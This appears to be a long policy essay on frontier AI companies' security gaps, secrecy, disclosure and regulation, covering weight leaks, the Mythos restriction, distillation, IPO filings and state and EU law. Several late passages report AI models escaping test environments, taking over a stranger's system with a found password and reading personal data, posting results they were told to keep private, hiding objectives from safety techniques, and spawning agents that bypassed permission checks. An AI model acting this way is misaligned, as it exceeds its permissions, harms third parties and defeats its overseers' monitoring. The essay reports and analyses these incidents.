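Google DeepMind's promise is the easiest to check because it uses RAND's scale, but it is also the easiest to get out of. OpenAI's promise covers models the company uses only internally. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes this as unusual, but says the details of OpenAI's extra measures are vague or missing.

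Anthropic's changes are the easiest to follow because it describes most precisely whom it is trying to stop. In March 2025 it promised new protections before it released any model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 protections, which aren't meant to stop states that specifically target the company. The policy's reason for excluding them was that tests should confirm that the model wouldn't add much to the harm such attackers could already do. That month Anthropic also made the exception for insiders that Habryka and Karnofsky later argued about.

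The original reason for excluding states, that they didn't need the model, made sense for the models of 2025. It is hard to apply to the Mythos models, which Anthropic said in August 2026 were capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. By then the company was defending the exclusion by saying that no developer could meet the higher standard needed to stop states.

Anthropic made a similar argument in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that one company could not achieve some of the strictest protections alone, and cited RAND's 2024 finding that SL5 was not yet possible. Six months later, RAND published its design for SL5 data centres. The design makes "not yet possible" too broad a claim, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, because it doesn't cover training.

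The other reason for making security promises depend on what rivals do is that a thief needs to steal only one model. If three companies have equally capable models and two of them are at SL2, moving the third to SL4 gives the public little extra protection. This argument is sound for equally capable models, but it fails for a company in the lead, because a thief could not get a model as capable from anyone else. Also, if every developer waits for the others to improve their security, none of them will.

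Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that AI companies sometimes come to regret their own safety rules. But he thinks the bar for changing a rule should be much higher than it is, especially when some event is pending, and that companies should be willing to keep following rules they have come to think are dumb, even when doing so causes them real harm. Otherwise outsiders can learn from a written promise only what a company finds convenient at the moment.

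### What thieves and careless people have taken

The best-known leaks of model weights began with copies that the developer had shared. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta asked some websites to remove them but kept sharing the model with researchers, and in July it released the next version's weights to almost anyone. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Mistral's chief executive suggested that the person who posted it credit the company. RAND counts at least one of these leaks, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

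People have also taken code and designs. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about AI chips while working with Chinese start-ups. Google referred him to law enforcement, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Ferra.ru's *Google и др. раскритиковали за слабую защиту ИИ* uses his case to illustrate the danger of espionage. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, who learned of it from the press a year later.

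Anthropic had three lapses in quick succession in 2026, two of them simple mistakes. In March a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview before its planned announcement. Later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an access key. The key let them use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was limiting to selected organisations, for about two weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors could query the model but did not gain access to its weights.

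None of these cases required the skills of an intelligence service. Most involved a plain error or someone the company or its partners had trusted, and SL2 and SL3 measures address both. But the public record is a biased sample. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state operations they knew about had never become public.

### Too little incentive, or too hard a problem

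AI companies and their critics explain the security gap differently. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, rejects the view that developers already have enough reason to act responsibly. He argues that they still operate like commercial technology companies when they should be treated as strategic national assets. Anthropic emphasises that no developer can yet stop an attack by a capable state and that government has to help.

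The evidence suggests that companies have not done most of what is feasible, so difficulty is probably not the main obstacle. RAND (2024) listed seven priorities, published with its security scale, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. All seven were feasible within a year, but none was in wide use. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* later put most developers at SL2 or SL3. In December 2026, two and a half years after RAND published the scale, two of the richest AI companies were still not clearly at SL3, which RAND thinks takes at most a year to reach.

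Anthropic's own reports suggest that it was missing some ordinary precautions. It had expected to need 5% to 10% of its employees working in security, and in May 2025 the figure was 5.2%. In 2026 one of its employees gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover any of these agents. The company learned of the problem only from the damage, so it might not have noticed a thief on the same cluster who caused none. It believes the deletion was an accident but has no record to confirm this.

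The evidence suggests that firms do have some incentive to invest in security. In April 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. Anthropic says its security team started this because Mythos was worth stealing and its exposure was growing faster than its defences. The leaks of the previous month may also have helped persuade people. By late November the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

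Anthropic then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. He added that he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

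A six-week delay would use up half of a company's three-month lead. Anthropic could afford to wait after its share sales, but it could have spent the money on going faster. The delay is therefore better evidence than any written promise that the company is willing to give up time for security.

It also fits the theory that a firm protects what it would lose. Anthropic increased its spending once it had a model that it thought well-resourced attackers would want, and the work should help keep out competitors and criminals as well as spies. The theory predicts a shortfall mainly in defences against states. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has proposed that US law should require security for model weights, which suggests that it doesn't expect commercial pressure to be enough either.

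At the highest levels of security, the difficulty of the task explains more of the shortfall. RAND notes that hackers have breached several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. Companies can't easily find out what foreign spies can do, so Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. The breaches at intelligence agencies suggest that government help would improve the odds but not guarantee success.

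But cost and difficulty are hard to separate even at SL5. If RAND is right that companies could build its secure data centres today, they lack a customer. Few businesses would pay extra for a model with limited connections and fixed software. A government could buy that protection for the models it considers most dangerous, as it pays for other defences that no single customer would fund.

Timing weakens the incentive further. Arnold argues that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months. A company that waits until its model is worth a top-priority operation will have started too late, but until then it has no commercial reason to start. Cheaper security would help, and AI may provide some of it. Anthropic is already using Claude to help replace outside software with more secure in-house versions. But attackers will have similar tools, and they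 need only one flaw that the defenders missed.

RAND's timetable makes the incentive explanation testable. A company that began work on the 262 controls when they were published in August 2026 should reach SL3 by August 2027. If OpenAI and Anthropic have not reached it by then, it will be hard to blame the difficulty of the task, since they have the instructions and plenty of money. If they reach SL3 and then stop, the protections still missing will be those that commercial interest was never likely to pay for.

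## Whether secrecy protects the public or the firm

Anthropic blacked out six caveats in its August 2026 risk report. They might have shown thieves where its security controls are weak, but the redactions also keep customers and investors from reading them. Much of the secrecy at AI companies has both effects, so readers can infer little about a company's motives from secrecy alone. They can learn more by asking who gains from a particular secret and whether the company could have shared it with someone in confidence.

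### What companies withhold

| What stays secret | Who gains from silence | Who could learn it in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | the company, and the public if the model is dangerous | testers, who can usually work on the company's machines without a copy |
| Training methods and data | mostly the company, though some methods would help reckless developers | auditors and regulators |
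| The reasoning a model writes before it answers | mostly the company, because rivals can train on it | safety testers |
| Dangerous findings, such as a flaw in common software | the public, until someone fixes the flaw | whoever can fix it |
| Results of safety tests | the company if they are bad, the public if they would guide an attacker | government testers and auditors |
| Incidents | mostly the company | regulators, victims and other developers |
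| Models that only employees use | the company, which avoids alerting rivals | government testers |

The case for secrecy is strongest when a dangerous flaw remains unfixed, and usually weakest when an incident is over. The hacker who stole information from OpenAI's messaging system in 2023 already knew what had happened, so by staying silent the company mainly kept the theft from customers, regulators and other developers who might have checked their own systems.

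### From open publication to the GPT-4 report

OpenAI at first encouraged its researchers to publish, partly for practical reasons. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, but that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. OpenAI released the email in 2024, during its dispute with Musk.

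In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released smaller versions first and the full one nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Its safety explanation is believable because it had no product to protect at the time and released the full model when the danger failed to appear.

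OpenAI was already selling its models by March 2023, when its GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. The report gave competition and safety as the reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the moment, though he expected that to change. He was probably right that competition mattered more. Knowing how many chips trained GPT-4 would help a competitor, but not someone who wanted to use it to write malware. OpenAI also promised to give more technical details to outsiders who could advise it on what to publish, so it evidently thought some people could safely know them.

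### Two attempts to measure disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into a model, such as data and chips; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and the measures against theft; and 36 cover how people use it. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers collected the information on the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

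The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Meta lost 29 points in a year, half its score, while OpenAI lost 14 and Anthropic lost five.

Part of the fall in scores comes from changes in method. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added new companies, and in 2024 every company prepared its own report, which tends to raise scores. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

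Companies revealed least about their training data, their training compute, how customers use their models and what effect this has on the economy. Little of that would help a terrorist. A list of data sources would help competitors, and it would also help authors who think a company copied their books. (Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.)

The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open, which partly supports the claim that business customers reward good behaviour. But the top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, are not at the frontier and have fewer valuable secrets.

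The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) measures something closer to safety. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B−, and no other company scored above a D+. This grade covers more than disclosure, since one of its ten indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised.

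The leading firms' overall scores have risen slightly since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). On a scale of up to 4.3, Anthropic rose from 2.64 to 2.66, OpenAI from 2.10 to 2.28 and Google DeepMind from 1.76 to 2.01. xAI's score fell from 1.23 to 0.65, and for the first time since the index began, it did not return the institute's questionnaire.

The two indexes are compatible, because a company can publish longer safety documents while revealing less about its data and compute. We would expect this if it mainly hides what competitors and litigants could use. But the longer documents may still be unverified. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that official reports were truthful, and it could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights because companies rarely disclose it. Its reviewers found that almost no company had a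 genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it said that outside testing finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations. In a statement Willison quotes, Anthropic said it limited access because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. According to *Project Glasswing*, the company's page about the programme, 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use.

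Others suspected different motives. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier called the affair a marketing stunt. *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Richard Whaling, a researcher at a security start-up. He shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse but thought the company also lacked the chips to serve such a large model to everyone.

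Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides the best check on the danger, combining about 15 tests of hacking ability. Most of the tests measure whether a model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the public could use, was only two or three months ahead.

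Some earlier comparisons had found the two companies' models about equal. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside testing put GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version of GPT-5.5, level with Mythos. Epoch AI explains that some tests had used an early version of Mythos and others were too easy for both models to show a difference.

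The evidence that Mythos was much better at finding flaws is weaker. In April, 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at a rate 142% above their 2025 level, and in May 262% above it, but they had also started spending far more on the search. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos.

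A shortage of compute is a weaker explanation for the limited access to Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that in the spring Anthropic asked to give about 70 more companies access, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The White House objected, citing both security and compute. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, but Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes the company's reply that "compute is not a constraint".

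Anthropic is unlikely to have been desperately short of chips, since it tried to double the number of users. But it could still have had enough compute for 120 organisations and too little for millions of subscribers, who need much more. It could also have dealt with a shortage by raising the price, but unlike an invitation list, a higher price would not have kept out a rich attacker.

The publicity helped Anthropic, which was valued at about $380 billion and was reportedly preparing to list its shares. Paulo Shakarian, a professor at Syracuse University, told Nolan that the programme was responsible and would also appeal to chief security officers, who influence what large companies buy. The launch partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, all of which supply Anthropic or invest in it. These companies run or build much of the world's computing infrastructure, so any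 sensible list of defenders would include them, but the arrangement still let some of Anthropic's funders use its best model before their smaller competitors could.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company had gone from considering no safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* raises the cynic's question of why Anthropic would release Fable if Mythos was so dangerous. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 except that it declines or limits its answers on certain subjects, including security and biology. The release was therefore consistent with what Anthropic had said in April, provided the safeguards worked.

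The US government was not convinced that they did. Within days it ordered Anthropic to restrict both models on national security grounds, and it lifted the order on 30 June, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar calls this the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company that its models were not safe for the public. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request.

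Officials who were in a dispute with Anthropic had no reason to help it advertise. Their reaction and Epoch AI's figures make danger the best explanation for why Anthropic restricted the model. A desire for publicity better explains why it announced the model prominently instead of quietly giving it to a few defenders.

### Hidden reasoning and distillation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers usually show customers only a summary. When OpenAI introduced this practice in 2024, it cited competitive advantage, a better experience for users and the chance to monitor the reasoning.

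The need to monitor a model's reasoning is a serious argument for keeping that reasoning secret. If customers could read everything, a company would want to train the model to keep its reasoning polite and inoffensive. The model might then learn to leave out objectionable reasoning, and staff looking for signs of deception would see less. But this argument only justifies hiding the text from customers, not from safety testers. METR, an independent testing group, was able to read GPT-5's reasoning when it evaluated the model in 2025.

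The competitive reason for hiding a model's reasoning is to hinder distillation, the training of another model on its outputs. The other model can learn a method from the steps that solve a difficult problem, but little from the answer alone. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $25 per million tokens, 16 million exchanges would have cost $800,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model.

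Anthropic presents distillation as a public danger as well as a commercial one, because a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists distillation as one of seven areas of harm, alongside biological misuse and surveillance. The report's only case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was a distillation case. Fable 5 also refuses requests about distillation, as it does those about security or chemistry.

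These harms don't always occur together. As with stolen weights, a cheap copy that only writes spreadsheets mainly hurts Anthropic. The public is worse off only if the copy can do something dangerous that the original would refuse. A better report would separate the two harms, for instance by stating whether the copied exchanges were about office work or finding flaws in software.

Developers also accept some copying. At least one cloud company in the FTC study planned to distil its partner's models, so a contract could let a funder do what an outsider does through fraud. The contract makes an important legal difference, but it doesn't ensure that the resulting model has good safeguards.

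### Unpublished discoveries about encryption

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency disclosed that several AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that affect encryption now in use. Neither the agency nor the companies published the details. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that an official said the warning did not concern the cryptographic research Anthropic had published two days earlier, and declined to name the companies.

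Here the companies seem to have given up publicity by staying silent. A firm could have drawn attention by announcing that its model had weakened the encryption that protects banks, but the discoverers remain anonymous. Anthropic did publicise a different result in July, when its model found an attack that halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a digital signature method. But HAWK was still under review as a possible standard, as CyberScoop reports, so its designers could respond before anyone depended on it. Publishing a flaw in a system that millions of people already use is much riskier.

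A firm can warn the public about a danger without revealing the details. Spies can collect encrypted messages now and read them once they have a method, so organisations with lasting secrets need to change their encryption before an attack becomes practical. The US government has brought forward its deadline for changing the encryption on federal systems from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Britain aims to switch its most important services by 2031 and the rest by 2035.

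If a hostile state has a 2% chance each month of independently making the same discovery, the chance that it does so is 22% within a year and 62% within four years. Withholding the details gives the people who have to make the change more time, but this helps only if they know they should hurry.

Withholding the details prevents independent cryptographers from checking the claim. On 30 November, Anthropic published its theoretical attack on some newer forms of encryption, and a panel of specialists assessed it within days. They found no practical break, and one of them, Christopher Peikert, said that some designs now looked more secure. Outsiders have to rely on officials for the unpublished discoveries. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the main discovery "valid" and said it related to algorithms in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action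 on AI encryption threat*. He added that 70% of British internet traffic already had newer protection.

Private disclosure also carries risks. Gongora's *Digital security* recounts that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said AI companies had briefed him but he couldn't reveal the details. When someone asked what was affected, he told them to assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older families of public-key encryption. That advice was useful to defenders, but it also suggested to attackers where to look. The National Security Agency, which breaks codes as well as making them, could also use an undisclosed weakness to spy on people who had not yet upgraded.

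### How OpenAI used equity to keep people quiet

Former employees are often the outsiders who know most about a developer. Until 2024 OpenAI had strong financial leverage to keep them quiet. It paid staff partly in profit-sharing units, which could be worth millions of dollars for long-serving employees.

Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that employees who left OpenAI could lose units they had already earned if they refused to sign a separation agreement. The agreement forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that they had made this promise. People who kept their units could normally sell them only in sales that OpenAI organised, and the company could exclude them from those sales.

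A company ordinarily has to offer something, such as extra severance pay, in return for a promise not to criticise it. OpenAI could seek this kind of silence without offering anything extra, by threatening to take back pay that people had already earned. Someone with $2 million in units who knew of a neglected safety problem would have had to give up that money to stay free to talk about it.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned units, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then reported that company documents bearing his signature gave OpenAI broad powers to take units back. Later that month OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their units, and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. In July whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements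 had also discouraged staff from going to regulators. In October OpenAI published a policy for raising concerns.

Safety can't justify banning former staff from criticizing their employer. A confidentiality agreement can already forbid them to reveal weights, training methods or the details of a dangerous flaw, and still leave them free to say that the company rushes its tests. OpenAI's retreat from such bans did not end them elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in 2026, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a former employee's promise not to disparage Meta.

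### Open weights

A company that releases its model's weights gives up its most valuable secret. The best argument for doing so is that if only a few companies have capable models, their founders, boards and suppliers decide who may use them, at what price and for what purpose. With open weights, a hospital can run a model on its own computers, keep its patients' records in the building, and continue using it if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its terms.

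Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. When Anthropic announced Mythos, Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who complained that nobody outside the company could evaluate the model. With open weights, any competent researcher can examine a model, and a small software project can use it to find flaws in its own code without waiting for an invitation.

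A developer can't take back weights that people have downloaded, and users can train away the safeguards. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst in a December comparison of how leading models behave as agents. This may partly reflect who makes them, since the companies with the largest safety teams mostly keep their weights closed. Mistral, which came last in the July safety index, said the index did not suit its way of developing models.

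The danger of releasing a model's weights depends heavily on timing. If attackers can already use an equally capable model, another open release adds little danger. If Anthropic had released the weights of Mythos Preview in April, attackers would have had a tool seven months ahead of the trend before anyone had repaired the flaws it could exploit. So the case for openness is poor for the first model with a new dangerous ability, but becomes good once defenders have had time to prepare.

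A company that releases its model weights isn't necessarily open about everything else. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, an average transparency score of 30 out of 100.

Companies often have commercial reasons for releasing weights, as well as for withholding them. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that giving models away would not hurt Meta's revenue because the company did not make its money by selling access to them. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system the way Meta's apps depend on Apple's phones. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Meta released its next flagship model, Muse Spark, in 2026 without downloadable weights. By then it had spent heavily on new researchers and data centres, which gave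 it a commercial reason to keep the results to itself.

Chinese developers have their own reasons for releasing model weights. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the advantage from keeping a model closed would not last, and that publishing attracted talented people. Open weights also help developers reach foreign customers who would never send their data to a server in China but may run a Chinese model on their own servers. Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, can profit when more people run its free Qwen models. In 2025 it kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, for its own paid service, which suggests that it does not release the others purely on principle.

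### A test for claims of safety

If a company withholds information only because publishing it would endanger people, it has no safety reason to hide that information from a qualified outsider who will keep it confidential. Refusing to show it to any outsider therefore suggests that the company is protecting itself. This is a weak test of the company's motives unless the outsider sees the evidence itself rather than a summary and is free to publish a conclusion, including that the company refused to cooperate.

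Anthropic's claims about Mythos held up fairly well under outside scrutiny. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, confirmed that the model was more capable than earlier ones, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. The companies that found weaknesses in encryption also told governments. OpenAI's departure agreements prevented outside scrutiny, because people who signed them could not even reveal that they existed.

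Most safety tests fall in between. Companies invite outsiders to examine their models, but the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their testers, and that other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish. If several developers paid into a common fund and someone else chose the testers, no tester would depend on pleasing one company.

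The test is harder to apply to training methods because the people best qualified to judge whether a method is dangerous mostly work for competitors or may soon join one. A developer can have an honest commercial reason to withhold a method from them, but it should then say that it is protecting a trade secret rather than call the secrecy a safety precaution.

An outside security expert could read the six caveats in Anthropic's risk report in an afternoon and say publicly whether they change the report's conclusions, without telling thieves which controls are weak.

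## Whether law or public ownership would change the incentives

Anthropic can decide whether to let an outside expert read those six caveats, but it had less choice about what to tell investors. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the main risks it faces, and if it leaves out something important, buyers who lose money can sue without proving that it meant to mislead them. Governments could go further by setting safety rules for every developer or by owning the most capable models.

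### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 June. The SEC's staff had almost five months to comment before the public saw the document on 26 October, 24 days before trading began. Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. SpaceX's risk factors filled 38 pages, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026).

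Long risk disclosures are poor evidence of candour, because a company loses almost nothing by adding a warning but can be sued for omitting one. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also makes clear that the SEC doesn't vouch for the filing's contents.

The disclosures about past events are more useful than the warnings. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to protect its weights and other intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. This may be the same delay that Amodei announced on 30 November, in which case investors could read about it five weeks before he explained it to everyone else. The shares rose about 7% after his announcement, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next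 AI model*. The rise is only weak evidence that investors reward caution, since they could already read in the prospectus about a delay for the same reason.

Anthropic also described how four of its models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet by mistake. One model, stuck on an impossible task, found a stored password, took over a stranger's system as administrator, changed its settings and read someone's personal data. These appear to be the four incidents Anthropic had disclosed between July and September, although NDTV calls them previously undisclosed. Anthropic did not identify the system's owners in the filing.

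Other warnings concern models that Anthropic uses itself. Claude writes much of the company's code and does a growing share of its safety research, so a misbehaving model could corrupt the work meant to detect its misbehavior. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

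Much of the rest is too general to be useful. Anthropic warns that people may get around its safeguards, or that the safeguards may be outdated or switched off by accident, NDTV Profit reports. It also warns that agents could delete data or move money "before effective intervention is possible", according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. Both warnings would be true of a careful company and of a reckless one, so they don't help an investor tell the two apart. Anthropic also warns that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe, without indicating how likely one is. Elsewhere, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions this danger only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic is trying to sound like a normal company.

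Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone other than investors. The existing prospectus can't easily cover those risks, because securities law exists to protect investors.

### Reporting a theft

Now that it is listed, Anthropic must also report some security failures as they happen. A 2023 SEC rule gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must describe what happened and the likely effect on its business, but not technical details that would hinder its response. The US attorney general can delay the disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety. Companies must also describe each year how they manage cybersecurity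 risks.

The theft of Anthropic's best model would almost certainly be material, but a lesser incident might not be. If criminals stole an older model and Anthropic lost $200 million in sales, that would be about 1% of its quarterly revenue. The criminals might do $2 billion of damage to hospitals with it, but investors would care mainly about how much of that Anthropic had to pay. The company has to consider its reputation as well as its immediate losses, but it judges materiality itself. The four-day filing period starts only when it has done so, which means a theft it never detects will not appear in any filing.

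The rule also covers attacks on a company's own systems and information. If a company's model breaks into somebody else's computers, the victim may have more to report than the developer. A developer that isn't publicly listed, such as OpenAI in July 2026, has no duty to report under the rule.

### California, New York and the European Union

Laws written for AI are at least designed around the danger to the public. The most important are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The EU has also published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

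| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | since January 2026 | from January 2027 | duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Strictest duties fall on | developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | much the same companies | developers that offer models in the EU trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| The public gets | a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | much the same | summaries, where these help to reduce serious risks |
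| Officials get | summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | similar summaries | the full framework and a report on each model |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Security of weights | describe it | describe it | set a goal that covers insiders and non-state attackers, and meet it |
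| Whistleblowers | protection for staff who work on the gravest risks | left to general employment law | protection under the EU's general whistleblower law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California lets companies black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must describe the kind of information they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A regulator who later suspects that a company hid something embarrassing can check that version. The EU also protects trade secrets, but its officials receive the full documents from the start.

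California's law sets no minimum standard of safety. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project says the law requires companies to publish more about their practices without requiring the practices to be any good. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which will also require outside audits starting in January 2028. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own plan, but not whether the plan is adequate.

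California can fine large AI developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. This makes their safety promises more credible, but it also gives them a legal reason to promise less and keep their frameworks vague. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic turned its strictest security measures from promises into recommendations for the whole industry. It gave other reasons for the change, and they may be the real ones.

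The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The developer in the earlier example, which would lose $2 billion from a theft, did best by spending $208 million on security. A $1 million fine for each theft would raise that spending by only about $50,000. A $1 billion fine would raise it to $249 million and cut the chance of theft from 5% to 3.3%.

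Only the EU can impose a fine of that size. Its limit is 3% of revenue in the previous financial year. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the 12 months to September 2026 at $35 billion, which would make the limit just over $1 billion. But the EU fines companies for neglecting their duties, so a developer that set a modest security goal and met it might not be fined after a theft.

The US government has relied more on cooperation. A federal order of 2 June 2026 lets developers give officials access to models before release but doesn't require it. Later that month, the government made Anthropic restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their release. A developer that expects the same treatment has good reason to show officials its next model early. The arrangement is therefore less voluntary than it looks, but it depends on how willing officials are to intervene, and companies can't know in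 advance what standard they must meet.

### Did OpenAI have to report its escaped models?

In July 2026 OpenAI reported two incidents within a week. In the better-known one, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards and a more capable unreleased model broke out of a test of hacking ability and into a database at Hugging Face. In the other, an unreleased model that OpenAI had told to keep some test results private hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use, improved the safeguards and then let staff use it again.

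California's law was the only one of the three American laws in force. It requires a report in four situations:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
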